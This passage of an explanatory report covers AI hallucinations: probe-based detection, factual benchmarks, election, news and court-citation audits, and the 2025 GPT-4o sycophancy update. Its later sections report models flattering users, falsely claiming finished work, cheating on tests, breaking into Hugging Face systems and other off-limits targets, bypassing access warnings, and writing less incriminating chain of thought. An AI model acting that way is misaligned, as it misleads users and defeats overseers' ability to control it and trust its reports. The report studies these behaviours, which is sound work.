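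Changing these features had roughly the expected effects. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a researcher on the study who has also written papers, the model declined without any intervention.

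If this explanation is right, post-training had taught Haiku to abstain, but it did so when a name was unfamiliar rather than when it lacked the fact. Unfamiliar names and missing facts usually go together, because the corpus contains more facts about people who appear in it often. Haiku should then invent answers to obscure questions more often when the person is famous than when the person is unknown. A handful of prompts can't establish that pattern, and the measurements all come from one finished model, so they don't show at which stage of training the default arose.

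The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not make the model decline. Changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Detecting a falsehood from the internal state

Other researchers train probes directly on the difference between right and wrong answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) sets out to do this before the model has written anything. For a prompt $x$, its probe estimates

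$$p^*=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is incorrect}]$$

where $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model would give the correct birthday in 30 per cent of attempts, $p^*$ is 0.7, whichever date it happens to write this time.

Internal vectors carry some information about errors the model is about to make. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the vectors for hallucinated and well-supported answers formed partly separate clusters. *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B with one style of prompt lost less than 5 per cent of its performance when tested with another, on questions from the same trivia set.

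Moving to other questions is much harder. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both linear probes and the leading detectors were close to random outside the data they had been trained on, even when the new questions had a similar structure. The likely reason is that they had learned features of a particular dataset. For example, if a model usually gets questions about small villages wrong, a probe can score well by detecting villages, without detecting anything about the model's uncertainty. (The preference model in Naboulsi's citation study had a similar weakness, since it relied mostly on the number of citations.)

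*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) also found that a method based on the model's confidence did better than a probe on unfamiliar kinds of question. This is surprising because a confidence score is a single number, while the internal vector contains far more information. The paper suggests that the extra detail misleads the probe when the questions change.

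*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes that use the internal vectors of a separate "observer" model, which processes the finished text with no access to the model that wrote it. On question answering from HaluEval, a dataset the probes had not been trained on, they reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results were weaker for dialogue and summaries. If another model can detect a falsehood from the text, a successful probe on the writer's own vectors doesn't prove that the writer had represented its answer as false.

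A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the false answers and 15 per cent of the correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9. It catches 40 false answers but also flags about 142 correct ones, so fewer than one in four of its warnings is right. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more false answers.

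## Errors recorded in deployed chatbots

Records of chatbots in use can show how often errors occur and what they look like, but not which stage of training caused them. This is because a deployed chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, search tools and filters, and companies change all of these together. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong dates in June than in May, its developer may have trained a new model, connected the old one to a better search engine or told it to decline questions more often.

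Two audits of chatbot answers about the November 2026 US elections reported very different error rates. According to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026), the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of the answers. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of the answers from eight models. The news agency AFP, which circulated Forum AI's figure, did not say how many questions the company had asked or how it had marked the answers. The difference could come from harder questions, stricter marking or different models.

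The non-profit judged that 13.9 per cent of answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and a third of Claude's answers failed. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used a programming interface, where some of Claude's protections might have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared results with and without the programming interface and found them similar.

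### What the hallucination rates measure

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This fraction excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the chance that an answer is wrong. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so there is no penalty for abstaining.

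In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these. All figures except the net scores are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
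|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than any other model, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Excluding partly right answers, about 24 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. Its net score was not among the three highest, so it can't have answered much more than 48 per cent of the questions correctly, and it must have abstained or answered only in part on about half or more of them.

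The best score rose from 13 to 54 in a year. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had a positive score, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise probably understates the improvement. Memorising the published questions doesn't explain the rise, because scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

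OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how many of the new model's responses contained any error, and how many repeated the one the user had reported. It found substantially fewer errors from GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, than from the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that tend to produce hallucinations. The comparison may also favour Astra if many of the conversations came from Sol's users, since the sample would then over-represent Sol's mistakes.

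OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for Sol. This appears to count misleading claims by a model about its own capabilities. Astra's figure is therefore not comparable with Argon's 4 per cent, which concerns questions the model failed to answer correctly.

### A generation that got worse

Newer models have not always hallucinated less. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16 per cent for the older o1, 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini, and accuracy was 47, 59 and 36 per cent respectively.

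OpenAI expected the result for o4-mini, because smaller models hold less information about the world. It wrote that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right and more wrong ones, and that the cause needed more research. If the rates of correct answers and hallucinations are both shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37 per cent of questions, compared with 8 per cent for o3. Correct answers account for 12 points of this 29-point difference, and hallucinations for 17.

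Training on 0-or-1 rewards would have this effect, since such rewards favor making an extra attempt that succeeds 12 times in 29. OpenAI didn't test this explanation, though, and o3 differed from o1 in more than its rewards.

The trend did not continue with GPT-5-mini. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA example, it abstained on most questions, while its predecessor o4-mini almost always answered. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so training a model to reason does not have to make it guess.

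### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court cases involving AI hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. A party's accusation alone isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where a decision discusses suspected AI use without confirming it. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. That is about five new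 cases a day. In November, Hicks (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* and noted that most cases involved people representing themselves.

Vaquill downloaded the data and counted 1,492 US cases. People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A smaller British list, which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

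This growth is weak evidence that the models got worse, because more people now use chatbots to write court documents, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check for invented cases. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented case or contained one that went unnoticed.

The records also can't be used to link the errors to a kind of training, because only 117 of the 587 entries for US cases involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, though they may not give the version, and 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers.

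Many legal products search a database of real cases before they answer, but this doesn't eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in leading tools of this kind. Even when the search has put a real case in the context window, the model can misread or misdescribe it.

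Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Mississippi used an AI tool to draft a court order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law at issue and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge. These records show that an invented citation looks enough like a real one to get past trained readers, as one would expect from a model fitted to legal text. Naboulsi's experiment on the same error gives better evidence about its cause.

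### Audits of news answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published an audit of news answers with the BBC. EBU (2025) describes it as a second round of work that the BBC had begun in a study published that February. Journalists checked answers from four assistants, and 45 per cent had at least one significant issue, meaning a problem that could materially mislead a reader. Radiodays Europe gives the figure for each assistant:

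- Gemini, 76 per cent
- Copilot, 37 per cent
- ChatGPT, 36 per cent
- Perplexity, 30 per cent

The 45 per cent figure includes sourcing problems, which affected 31 per cent of answers, as well as major accuracy problems, including outdated information, which affected 20 per cent. It is therefore not a rate of false statements. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* attributes Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing. The assistants declined to answer less than 1 per cent of questions.

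The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first round. The EBU wanted to continue the audits on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe models that companies have since replaced.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right and rejected well-known myths, but that some gave different answers to the same question on different days. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models sometimes gave the correct year, 2025, and sometimes 2022.

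Many of the mistakes were old facts presented as current. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. In the EBU's audit, an assistant named Francis as pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Both statements were true when people wrote the training text, so a model that fit that text perfectly would still produce them. The mistakes occurred because the training data was old and a search failed or never ran.

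Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of 1 August. Better recall would not have prevented this error, because Gemini had the right numbers and combined them incorrectly.

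### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophancy episode of spring 2025 is unusual among recorded chatbot errors because OpenAI publicly described what it had changed. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of a user, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

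Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

Within days, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas or applauding someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

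In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Under the RLHF formula, a modest new signal could tip the balance. Suppose that the old reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an equally probable frank one, so that at $\beta=0.1$ the model flatters in 5 per cent of cases. If user ratings then add 0.5 to the flattering answer's reward, the figure rises to 88 per cent. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

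This is the strongest field evidence that a reward can cause an error. The behaviour appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI withdrew it. But withdrawing the update reversed every change at once, and OpenAI's post gives no result for a model with only the rating signal removed. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is its own judgement, although it agrees with the theory and with research on human preference data.

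Chatbots were still sycophantic in November 2026, when researchers from Unesco and University College London found that models repeatedly gave up correct statements about climate change when a user objected, according to Omni's *Studie*, which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Chatbots do better when the falsehood is part of the question. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions around false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A single question doesn't test whether they would keep to the correction if the user insisted.

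### False reports of finished work

A chatbot that can run programs and edit files can also make false statements about what it has done. It may report that it ran a test it never ran, or that a job is still running in the background when none is. Rewarding finished tasks could encourage this if the person or program assigning the reward relies on the chatbot's final report.

OpenAI measured how often its models misrepresented their work on coding tasks chosen to provoke this behavior. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that called for a web search while the search tool was unavailable. Sol left out the fact that it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra.

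These ratios don't measure how often false reports occur in normal use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to produce dishonest answers, and it ran both tests without the standard product instructions meant to prevent this behaviour. In a related set of simulated office tasks, adding a policy to the instructions about when to ask the user for approval reduced the share of runs in which Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

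### Cheating on tests

Some models cheat when they can't solve a problem. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered this when it estimated Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which Sol had cheated. A developer who counted cheating as success in training would encourage reward hacking.

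In July 2026, while working on very hard problems in a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents went well beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

OpenAI then built a test of this behaviour from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI placed a second string, easier to reach but off limits, in the surrounding test software. According to the launch announcement, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of runs and Astra in none. The system card, which OpenAI revised after the launch, gives Sol's figure as 55.4 per cent at the highest reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent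 of runs and failed without cheating in the rest.

OpenAI produced these figures about its own new product, and it acknowledges that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test offered only two planted targets in unusually hard problems. Astra did worse when a simulated workplace program denied access or displayed a warning, trying to get around the restriction in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol.

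OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets like these, but that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If the penalty caused the improvement, a change in the reward reduced an error that earlier rewards had probably encouraged. But OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and grading methods for Astra, and it hasn't published a comparison that separates the effects of these changes.

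### Whether the mix of errors has changed

The records partly fit the idea that chatbots have moved from inventing facts to cheating and misreporting their work as companies have relied more on checked rewards. The best models now give far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than those of 2025, and the most prominent reports of cheating concern models of 2026.

Most chatbots of 2023 couldn't run a program or edit a file, so they had little opportunity to cheat on a coding task or falsely claim to have finished one. The absence of early reports of this behavior is therefore weak evidence that it is new. Chatbots also still invent facts. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models of 2026, gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

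OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of its main investments in Astra, yet Astra cheated less than Sol in every test of this kind that OpenAI reported. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest that more reinforcement learning simply leads to more cheating. The criteria for reward may matter more than the amount of training that uses them.

A better test would give the same factual questions, mistaken objections and coding tasks to models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received. Deployed products don't allow this comparison, because companies change many things between releases and rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they used.

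Newer errors are also becoming harder to count. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, and found roughly half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with Sol. It identified this behaviour by examining the chain of thought, but the same system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Some of the drop may therefore be due to behaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.
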